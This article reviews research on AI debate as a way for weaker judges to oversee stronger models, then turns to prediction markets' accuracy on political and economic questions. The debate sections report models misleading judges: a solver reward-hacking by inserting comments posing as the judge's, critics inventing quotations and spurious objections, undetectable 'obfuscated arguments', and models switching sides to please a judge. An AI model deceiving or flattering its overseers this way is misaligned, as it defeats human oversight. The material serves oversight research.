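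In debate, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates won by the side with the correct answer. Making debaters more persuasive improves accuracy if the truthful side gains more than the lying side. This happened in the debates about these stories, probably because the truthful debater has more genuine quotations to choose from, while the other must explain them away. Consultants, by contrast, became more persuasive mostly when arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained the models to argue well for correct answers, so the search for better arguments mainly found new ways to deceive.

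All this depended on the software that checked quotations. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story to support that answer, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

### Is it the arguing or the evidence?

Two earlier studies had found that debate didn't help. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about similar stories, and to pick short passages in support. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages, and some saw the story, the passages and the arguments. The workers who saw the passages without the arguments did best.

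The writers in that study had not answered each other, so the team tried again with rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports much the same result. Judges who saw the story and passages chose correctly 74.8 percent of the time. Those who also read arguments and counter-arguments were correct 72.2 percent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

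These judges could skim the story, and the comparison group saw the same supporting passages, so the studies measured the value of the arguments alone. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, however, the 60 percent figure comes from people who had neither arguments nor quotations. Some of the gain from debate may come from debaters finding the right passages, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Finding passages can't explain the whole gain, because consultants could quote the story too, and people still did ten points better with debate than with consultancy.

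### When the judge lacks skill

A person who consults a chatbot about tax law or medicine can often look up the same documents the model learned from, but lacks the expertise to use them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate both when the judge lacked expertise and when the judge could not see the source text. The study used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and college-level science, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges.

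Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it did not always make judges more accurate than they were alone. Where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, although giving the judge the text helped more. On the text-only questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest judge less accurate. It also made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate as a judge. That model was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

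Kenton and colleagues also tested a model arguing for the answer it would have given anyway, as ordinary chatbots do. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84 percent of the time. Without an opponent, judges tended to agree with the model, and they did badly when it was wrong. With an opponent, they caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. Overall accuracy was no higher with the opponent, because the first model was right so often.

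*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in people. Its 192 participants answered hard questions with access to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 percent of them, and they knew it was right most of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate where GPT-4 was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. So a second opinion can be worth having to guard against mistakes, even when it doesn't raise the average score.

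### Cross-examination

The program that had to name its false digit in advance did much worse than the one that could change its claim. Debaters who use words can change their claims by being vague. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI studied in late 2019 how people without expertise could get correct answers from experts. Vagueness was one of the problems that led the team to add cross-examination.

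In another example with prime numbers, a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the claim into three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent attacks the first part, and 5 and 7 if the opponent attacks the second. Each answer sounds fine by itself, and the judge may never notice that the debater has counted 5 twice by changing what "between" means.

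A debater can choose a definition of "between" that suits where its argument is heading, so asking for one is not enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a stricter method, possible because the debaters are software. One debater erases the other's memory of the debate and asks it whether a statement is true. That answer then binds the other debater in the main debate. Without the memory, a dishonest debater can't tailor its answers to its current argument, so separate answers are likely to contradict each other. In theory, this method, called cross-examination, extends the range of problems a limited judge can settle from the class PSPACE to the larger class NEXP.

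*LM vs LM* (Cohen et al., 2023) used a simpler kind of cross-examination to catch factual errors. One model makes a claim, and a second questions it over several turns, looking for contradictions. If the first model gives an author's year of birth, the second might ask how old the author was when a particular novel was published. The method caught errors better than the alternatives tested. But it works by detecting inconsistency, so a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood could answer every question consistently and pass.

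### Flaws that nobody can find

In a follow-up that TYPE III AUDIO distributes as a recording, the OpenAI team reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even with cross-examination. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

Bob could win the debate about primes below a million by counting the primes in each half and seeing which total was wrong. Suppose Alice instead offers a 200-step argument in economics for a conclusion Bob knows is false. One step must be wrong, but every step looks plausible, and even Alice may not know which one it is. A step picked at random has a 1 in 200 chance of being the flawed one. Splitting the argument into halves doesn't help, because Bob can't tell which half contains the error. Bob could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a judge who accepted that reply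 would have to reject every long argument, including the sound ones.

Cross-examination can't expose Alice either, because Alice isn't hiding anything. A lie is easy to refute only when someone can find the flaw, and finding it in a long argument may take more work than either debater can do. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different format, in which one side breaks a claim into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. Elasky and colleagues class this as theoretical work, separate from the formats that experimenters have tried with real models.

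### People still gain from debate, and some models do

Newer results are mostly consistent with the older finding that debate is better than consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Nothing was hidden from the judges, but the human judges were not experts. The share of people who picked the true statement rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. In consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change. The starting figures are low partly because the researchers had about half the participants begin with a false belief about the topic.

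Those people would still have done better to ask a model, since GPT-5.2 was right 85 percent of the time without any debate on questions from the same set. Debate had a large effect on people, but it did not beat the best single source here.

Results for model judges were mixed, as they were in 2024. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but made no significant difference for two Gemini models or GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3 percent alone to 47.5 percent after reading both sides, about what guessing would achieve.

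Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of why some judges benefit and others don't. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judges on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

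| Debaters | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | none | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | none | 67% | 53% |

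In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge checked less often and tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Both problems occurred in the same pairs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, and five pairs is a small sample. But the result fits the earlier finding that very weak judges get nothing from a debate. It also suggests that a person who reads two chatbots' arguments without checking either may learn little from their disagreement.

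Most of the gain came from judges who stopped approving wrong solutions, and nearly all of it came from the critic's first statement. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals. This is in line with what Kenton and colleagues found about extra rounds. For chatbot users, one independent check of an answer may therefore help about as much as a long argument between two chatbots.

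These experiments provide little evidence on whether it matters if the two models come from rival companies. In most of them, both debaters were copies of one model, so the benefit came from giving the copies opposing goals. A competitor's model might notice errors that a copy would miss, but it might equally share the same false belief, and then neither would argue well for the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models are more convincing when they argue for what they already believe.

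### Training models to win

The debaters described so far had not been trained to debate. The 2018 proposal was to train them against each other, as programs have learned chess and Go. An early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that this training made judges more accurate. The most detailed evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that used reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to repeat whatever earned it a high score.

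They first trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge scoring its solutions. The solver's accuracy rose to 72.6 percent and then fell, but its scores kept rising because it had learned to mislead the judge. Most often, it added comments to the solution that read as if the judge had written them. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained such comments.

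The researchers then added a critic, which earned points whenever the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level as training went on, mostly avoiding the later collapse seen without a critic. Training with the true answers reached 77.3 percent, but those answers would not exist for the questions where people most need help. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training with the true answers. The critic had to learn alongside the solver, because a fixed critic gave results no better than having none.

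The critic also learned to win in ways that had little to do with truth. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it almost never did, because it scored only when the judge rejected the solution. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply helped. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the normal outcome of debate training unless the rules prevent it. They note that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy rose but critics exploited the judge with spurious objections.

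These were mathematics problems with definite answers, where a false claim is easier to expose than in an argument about economic policy, but it was still hard to convince the judge of the truth. In a further test, the researchers used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

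## Does debate still work when the judge already has a side?

The judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues had no reason to resist the better argument, because few people have strong feelings about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. But many people made up their minds about vaccines and climate change years ago. Mill expected open argument to inform bystanders but make partisans hold their views more firmly. If he was right, debate will fail on the questions that divide the public most.

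Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on people with opposing beliefs about COVID-19.

### Believers and sceptics

The researchers asked 650 people in the United States where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views. The other half, the sceptics, believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

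The judges had to decide whether claims about the pandemic were true or false. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently improves the outlook for hospital patients, and another was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, then answered again. The rounds were either consultancy or a debate between two copies of the model. The models could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including misinformation sites for any copy defending the false answer, but the judges saw only the arguments.

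After a debate, people were right on 70.1 percent of the claims, about ten points more than after consultancy. The gain was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. Both figures compare debate with a single adviser, not with what the judges believed at the start. Together with the paper's estimates of how the two groups differed under each format, they imply roughly these accuracy rates:

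| Judges | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 56% | 71% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 64% | 69% |

Mainstream judges gained more because they did so badly with a single adviser. Perhaps the sceptics were warier of a lone adviser, which would have protected them when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Or the difference may be due to chance, since neither the gap between the groups after consultancy nor the difference in their gains was statistically significant.

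A more serious weakness is that some of debate's lead may come from using better and more practised judges. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The chosen judges don't seem to have known more about the claims beforehand, because their first answers scored about the same in both rounds. But the researchers picked them for handling arguments well, which is the skill a debate judge needs. Randomly assigning people to the two formats would have avoided the problem.

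Some of the claims also didn't touch on a belief that people care about, so a sceptic could accept them without giving up any of their views. One was about whether flight led bats to evolve protection against viruses, and another was about whether men have more antibodies than women after exposure.

An early version of the paper tested climate claims only with AI judges. The published version adds human judges and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percent across the two topics. The difference on COVID-19 was about ten points, so the 4 percent figure is presumably for climate change.

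### Towards the truth or towards the middle?

Giving both sides equal time is risky when the evidence is lopsided. People may come away thinking that the question is open, whether they started out right or wrong.

The judges' confidence ratings help to show whether debate moved them towards the truth or merely left them undecided. A judge who gave every answer a confidence of 50 percent would have a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. The judges scored 0.272 before the debates, which is worse than that, and 0.231 afterwards. If they had all become undecided, they would have scored 0.25 and been right about half the time, but they were right 70 percent of the time. So they did move towards the truth, though part of the improvement probably came from overconfident judges becoming less sure. Their confidence was still a poor guide to their accuracy, because a judge who was right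 70 percent of the time and always gave a confidence of 70 percent would have scored 0.21.

Consultancy made the score worse, from 0.266 to 0.335, because people became very confident in answers that were often wrong.

It is harder to tell whether the people who began furthest from the evidence moved most. The sceptics gained less from debate, compared with consultancy, than the mainstream judges did, but the two groups finished about level. Hearing the other side doesn't seem to have hardened the sceptics' views, which Mill might have feared. The style of argument may have helped. Rahman and colleagues had two models classify the tactics in each transcript, and both identified the use of conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates, compared with 43 to 56 percent of the consultancies. Appeals to emotion were rare. The setting was also more favourable than in most political arguments,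 since the judges worked in private, were paid, and had no allies watching.

### Models that play the part of a judge

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models. They gave some of these models a persona, a description of a person to act out. Each persona copied a real participant's age, education, politics, religion and beliefs about COVID-19. In some debates, the debaters also received the persona and could adapt their arguments to it.

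| Judge | Correct after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (a small model), no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters knew | 78.5% |

GPT-4o became more accurate when it was given people's personas, which is odd because many of those people held mistaken beliefs. The personas don't seem to have made it judge more like them. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 66.1 percent of claims when it had that person's persona and on 67.9 percent when it had none. GPT-4o with personas was right 78.5 percent of the time and the human judges 70.1 percent, so they would agree on about 61 percent of claims even if their errors were unrelated. The 78.5 percent therefore describes GPT-4o under one set of instructions and is weak evidence about how real sceptics would judge.

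AI judges also bring prior knowledge to a debate. Qwen was 19 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, where it did barely better than chance. But it only sometimes did better after debate than with no arguments. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy for this judge came from avoiding the damage a single misleading adviser could do.

Telling the debaters about the judge's persona barely changed accuracy, which was 78.5 percent with that information and 77.3 percent without it. Both sides could tailor their arguments to the judge, so any advantage may have cancelled out.

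### When a model can choose its side

The experimenters assigned the sides in those debates, but in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), one debater could choose its side. The questions had no correct answers. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction, and others asked for opinions on contentious subjects.

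The researchers first established what each model "believed", meaning the position it took consistently. They put 300 questions to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question several times, and its most common answer counted as its position. The researchers then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. They concede that this is a fairly weak test of belief.

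Next they told the model about a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to argue. If a model had put duty ahead of revenge, for example, they described the judge as vindictive and fond of vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their earlier position for one that would suit the judge, but rarely did so without a description of the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would oppose them, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

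In the experiment, the second model had to take the side the first had not chosen, but rival chatbots outside the laboratory don't have to disagree. If both can infer a user's politics from the conversation, both may take the user's side, and the user will then see two independent sources agreeing.

### What if both debaters believe the same thing?

All four models won more often when they argued for the position they had taken beforehand. If both debaters share a view, one must argue against it and may do so less persuasively. These models shared some views even though they came from three companies. For instance, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise.

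On a factual question, a belief shared by both models helps the judge if it is true and hurts if it is false. Suppose the correct side wins 80 percent of debates when both models believe it, but only 60 percent when both believe the opposite. If the models are right on 85 percent of questions, the judge will be right on 77 percent. Asking one of the models directly would give the right answer on 85 percent. Debate would still be worth having on the other 15 percent, where the direct answer is always wrong and the judge is right 60 percent of the time. The judge needs debate most on these questions, but it is also less reliable there than on the rest.

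A rival company's model could help if it held the correct view and could argue for it with full force. This is a reason to prefer debaters from different developers, provided they disagree on the question.

However, the experiment doesn't establish that models argue worse against their own views. The judge, another model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a given question in about 85 percent of debates, whoever was arguing, despite instructions to be objective. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own views probably played a substantial role. If Haiku shared the debaters' views, the side they believed in would have won more often even without better arguments.

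A separate test had a similar result. GPT-5 compared arguments that a single model had written for and against its own position, without being told which were which. It rated the arguments against the model's position as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence. The researchers suggest that arguing for something one doesn't believe takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI. Both results would have a simpler explanation if the judge already agreed with the debaters.

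### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Many political arguments mix questions of fact with questions of value. Researchers can gather evidence on whether masks reduce the spread of a virus. But two people who agree on what the evidence shows may still disagree about whether a government should require masks, because one cares more about personal freedom and the other about public health.

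When a debate about values changes a judge's mind, nobody can measure whether the new position is an improvement. The judge's conclusion may depend on which company's model argued for it, or on who spoke last. In the study by Carro and colleagues, o3 won more than 70 percent of its debates, although every model argued both sides of every question. When the debaters spoke in turn instead of at the same time, the second speaker had a significant advantage in all but one of the pairings. On factual questions, the researchers could have checked how many wrong answers these advantages caused, but moral questions have no agreed answers to check against.

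People could still use such a debate to hear a good case for a position they reject, which wouldn't require a winner. They could also have the models argue only about the factual parts of a dispute. Rahman and colleagues did something similar by keeping claims with checkable facts and dropping any that were vague or out of date. Their results apply to whether masks work, but don't show how debate would affect people's views on whether the law should require masks.

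## How accurate are prediction markets on political questions?

In a prediction market, an exchange pairs up people who disagree, with no judge whose own views could sway the result. If one person pays 60 cents for "yes, this candidate will win" and another pays 40 cents for "no", the exchange holds the dollar and gives it to whoever is right. When more people want "yes" than "no" at those prices, the price of "yes" rises until the two sides balance.

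*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) treats the market price as an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each trader commits. Suppose 100 supporters of a candidate stake $20 each and put the chance of victory at 80 percent, while one well-informed trader stakes $8,000 and correctly puts it at 55 percent. The price is then 60 cents, although 100 of the 101 traders think it should be 80. The supporters pay 60 cents for a contract worth 55 on average, and the informed trader collects the difference. If the supporters keep overestimating their candidates' chances, they will have less money at each election, and the price will move closer to 55.

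Both camps trade at the same price on an exchange, so the exchange can't sell each camp its own version of events the way newspapers do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory. A trader who acts on a comforting belief also has to risk money on it.

### The record before 2024

Betting on American elections is older than polling. Between 1884 and 1940, the New York betting markets favored the winner of nearly every presidential election, according to Rhode and Strumpf. Bettors staked nearly $300 million in today's money in 1916, according to Free Systems' *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality*, but the markets became less accurate and less popular after the invention of polling.

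Modern prediction markets have a mixed record on political questions. Two small academic exchanges, the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, have matched or beaten major polling averages in some elections, despite limiting each trader to a few hundred dollars. But in the 2022 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model was more accurate than PredictIt, Polymarket and Manifold, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*.

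### Markets against polls in 2024

The 2024 election was the first with very large markets. Traders exchanged about $3.6 billion in the presidential market on Polymarket, an offshore, blockchain-based exchange. Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, opened its election markets only a month before the vote. Crane and Strumpf used trading records supplied by Kalshi to compare daily prices in that last month with three poll-based forecasting models. The table gives Brier scores, where lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

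| | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The presidential column contains 30 days of forecasts but only one event, so Crane and Strumpf overstate the result when they call it a decisive win for Kalshi. Polymarket's price gave Trump an average chance of 59.5 percent, and the models gave him 50 or 51. If Harris had won, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.35 for Polymarket and 0.25 for the models, reversing the ranking. The seven battleground states add less evidence than their number suggests, because Trump won all of them.

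The Senate races are a better test, and the markets and FiveThirtyEight were nearly equally accurate on them. In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight was clearly more accurate. Kalshi's House contracts had been open for only six days and had attracted $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 each, so traders could make little money by correcting a bad price. This problem matters more now that the exchanges list so many small races. By August 2026 they had opened 16 times as many markets on the midterm congressional elections as in 2024, according to ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026).

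### The Vanderbilt study and Kalshi's reply

Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University reached a much less favorable conclusion about the same election. In *Prediction Markets?* (2025), they examined more than 2,500 political markets over the final five weeks of the campaign and counted how often the price on the eve of the election was on the right side of 50 cents. PredictIt was right in 93 percent of its markets, Kalshi in 78 percent and Polymarket in 67 percent.

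Much of the difference in accuracy comes from what the exchanges let people bet on. Polymarket listed many niche questions, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly once Clinton and Huang controlled for the type of question. PredictIt was still more accurate, and markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type. Accuracy also looks higher when only elections are counted. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, a website that tracks Kalshi and Polymarket, reports that they predicted the winner in 85.9 percent of the elections that both list.

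Jack Such, who runs Kalshi's media relations, told DL News in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that Clinton and Huang had misunderstood prediction markets. He argued that calibration is the right test and that Kalshi is almost perfect by that standard. The objection to the headline percentages is sound. If an exchange lists 100 contracts at 65 cents and 65 of them pay out, its prices are perfectly calibrated, but Clinton and Huang's count would put its accuracy at 65 percent. The count also scores a price of 53 cents for Trump the same as a price of 60. This may be why PredictIt comes first in their study and last among the markets in Crane and Strumpf's.

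But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, so calibration alone can't settle the question. Clinton also replied that the paper was not mainly about accuracy. Its main finding was that prices for the same event differed between exchanges and often moved separately from day to day. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Trump contract and a Harris contract did not add up to a dollar. If someone can buy Trump at 57 cents on one exchange and Harris at 40 cents on another, they spend 97 cents and are practically certain to get a dollar back. Traders in an efficient market would do this until the gap closed.

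These gaps were mostly too small to mislead a voter. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 cents above Kalshi's, and few people would plan differently for a 60 percent chance than for a 57 percent one. Fees and betting limits also make small gaps unprofitable to close. Daily price changes are a bigger problem for anyone who treats them as new information about the race. In 58 percent of Polymarket's national presidential markets, prices that rose one day tended to fall the next. Tsang and Yang (2026) found that the jump in Polymarket's price after the Biden-Trump debate largely reversed, while the change after the assassination attempt on Trump lasted.

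### Political prices sit too close to 50 cents

Kalshi is almost perfectly calibrated on sport but not on politics. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. On Kalshi, the average gap between contract prices and how often the events happened was 0.8 percentage points in sport and 11.7 in politics, the largest gap among the six subjects.

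The errors ran in a consistent direction. Political favourites won more often than their prices implied, and outsiders won less often. Le measures this with a slope, b. Leaving aside a separate correction for any general lean towards "yes" or "no", the relationship is

actual odds = (odds implied by the price)ᵇ

A slope of 1 means prices can be read as probabilities, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50 cents. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. For political contracts between two days and a week before they closed, the slope b was 1.83. Raising 2.33 to the power of 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7, or a probability of roughly 83 percent. The table applies the same calculation to other periods.

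| Time until the contract closed | Politics: b | What 70 cents meant | Sport: b | What 70 cents meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 1.34 | 76% | 1.10 | 72% |
| 1 to 2 days | 1.52 | 78% | 1.08 | 71% |
| 2 days to a week | 1.83 | 83% | 1.04 | 71% |
| Over a month | 1.73 | 81% | 1.74 | 81% |

Many political contracts depend on the same election, so millions of trades amount to far fewer independent tests. Kalshi's political contracts in this study cover about 850 separate events. The pattern still held when Le accounted for this overlap, and it appeared on Polymarket and in most kinds of political contract, including those on governors and the mayor of New York.

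Political prices were still informative. They separated events that happened from events that didn't better than prices in any of the other five subjects. Past results suggest that political favourites are somewhat more likely to win than their prices imply, but they can still lose. In August 2026 both exchanges gave Francesca Hong overwhelming odds of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary, and Hong lost, as Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*. However, one upset is weak evidence about calibration.

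### Interest rates and inflation

Markets on economic policy can be tested more often, because the Federal Reserve sets US interest rates about eight times a year and the government publishes inflation figures every month. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compared Kalshi's prices since 2022 with professional forecasts and with federal funds futures, contracts that financial firms use to bet on interest rates.

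Kalshi's prices imply a probability for each possible interest rate. On the day before each Federal Reserve meeting, the rate with the highest probability was always the one the Federal Reserve chose. The futures did not have a perfect record, and the difference was statistically significant. However, the difference comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when investors were unsure whether the Federal Reserve would cut rates by a quarter or half a percentage point. Kalshi's traders correctly considered a half-point cut more likely.

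The comparison also favours Kalshi because rates move in quarter-point steps. A forecast of the most likely step can be exactly right, whereas futures give an average of the possible outcomes, which usually falls between two steps. When Diercks and colleagues calculated the same kind of average from Kalshi's prices, its typical error was 0.01 percentage points, the same as for futures. Kalshi's forecasts about five months ahead were roughly as accurate as those of the professionals the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys.

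On headline inflation, Kalshi's middle forecast missed by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's consensus of economists. This advantage is modest and has weak statistical support, and the two did not differ significantly on unemployment or on inflation without food and energy. A market that only matches the economists is still useful, because it updates its forecast all day, while a survey may be weeks old. Skilled forecasters may do better than some markets, though. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports an average score on central bank decisions of 0.102 for Good Judgment's own forecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket, where lower is better. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has an interest in that result.

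### What happens to partisan money

Critics in 2024 said the markets favoured Trump because young men who liked him dominated them. Kalshi's election traders were 86 percent male, and half were under 30. But Crane and Strumpf found that the people who traded least, and so seemed most likely to be betting out of loyalty to a candidate, mostly bet on Harris.

| Trades made | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Presidential bets favouring Trump | Return |
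|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

The loss of 55.9 percent depends heavily on Harris losing, so it is not a fair measure of what partisanship costs traders. Some of these traders may also have bet on the less likely candidate for the bigger payout. The direction of the bets is better evidence of partisanship. Crane and Strumpf estimated each trader's politics from the vote in their postcode. Among people who made one trade, the share of money on Republican candidates was 6.8 percentage points higher for likely Republicans than for likely Democrats. There was no gap among people who made more than 100 trades, who supplied 93 percent of the money.

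Experience doesn't seem to remove partisanship completely. Most of the money from heavy traders came from those who bought both sides of a contract at different times to profit from price changes, and these traders showed no partisan pattern. Heavy traders who mostly stuck to one side still had a partisan gap of 4.8 points. So the price stays fairly neutral largely because people with little interest in who wins do most of the trading.

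Betting limits keep much of that money out. On PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, registered Republicans placed 58 percent of their shares on Trump in 2016, while registered Democrats placed 36 percent on him. The limit may also be why PredictIt's price for Trump in 2024 stayed several cents below the prices on the larger exchanges.

### Large bettors and deliberate manipulation

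Without a limit on bets, one rich trader can make up a large part of the market. In 2024 a French trader known as Théo placed $42 million on Republican victories through four Polymarket accounts, according to DL News, and at one point held more than a fifth of the contracts that would pay if Trump won. The largest holder of Harris contracts had 7 percent. During this period Polymarket's price for Trump was one to two cents above that of Betfair, a British betting exchange, and 2.4 cents above Kalshi's. Those gaps are only a rough estimate of Théo's effect, because the exchanges might have differed anyway and traders elsewhere may have copied Polymarket's price.

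Théo seems to have been trying to make money. A manipulator is willing to lose money to change what other people believe, and has more reason to try now that CNN and CNBC have agreed to broadcast Kalshi's prices. Defenders of markets usually argue that other traders will quickly take the manipulator's money and push the price back. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this for *How manipulable are prediction markets?* in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade mainly for reputation and for winnings they can give to charity. In each market, they randomly chose whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone.

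Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A smaller follow-up using a currency exchangeable for dollars gave broadly similar results. Traders may have taken the new price as a sign that somebody had new information, and a five-point move is small enough to look plausible. The effect faded more in markets with more traders, and in markets where people could compare the price with another site's price for the same question.

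Manipulating a small market is also cheap. Manifold sets prices with a formula based on a pool of "yes" and "no" shares. If the pool holds 100 of each, a trader can move the price from 50 to 55 percent for about 10.6 units of the site's currency. With 1,000 of each, the same move costs about 106. The 2024 presidential markets were far larger, so a lasting distortion is much more likely in an obscure congressional race.

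### Traders with inside information

Some traders do know something that others don't. In the hours before the American and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, six new Polymarket accounts bought contracts that would pay out if it happened, some for as little as ten cents. They made about $1.2 million, according to *ForesightFlow* (2026). That April, federal prosecutors brought the first American criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market. They accused an army master sergeant of using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 in thirteen trades, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026).

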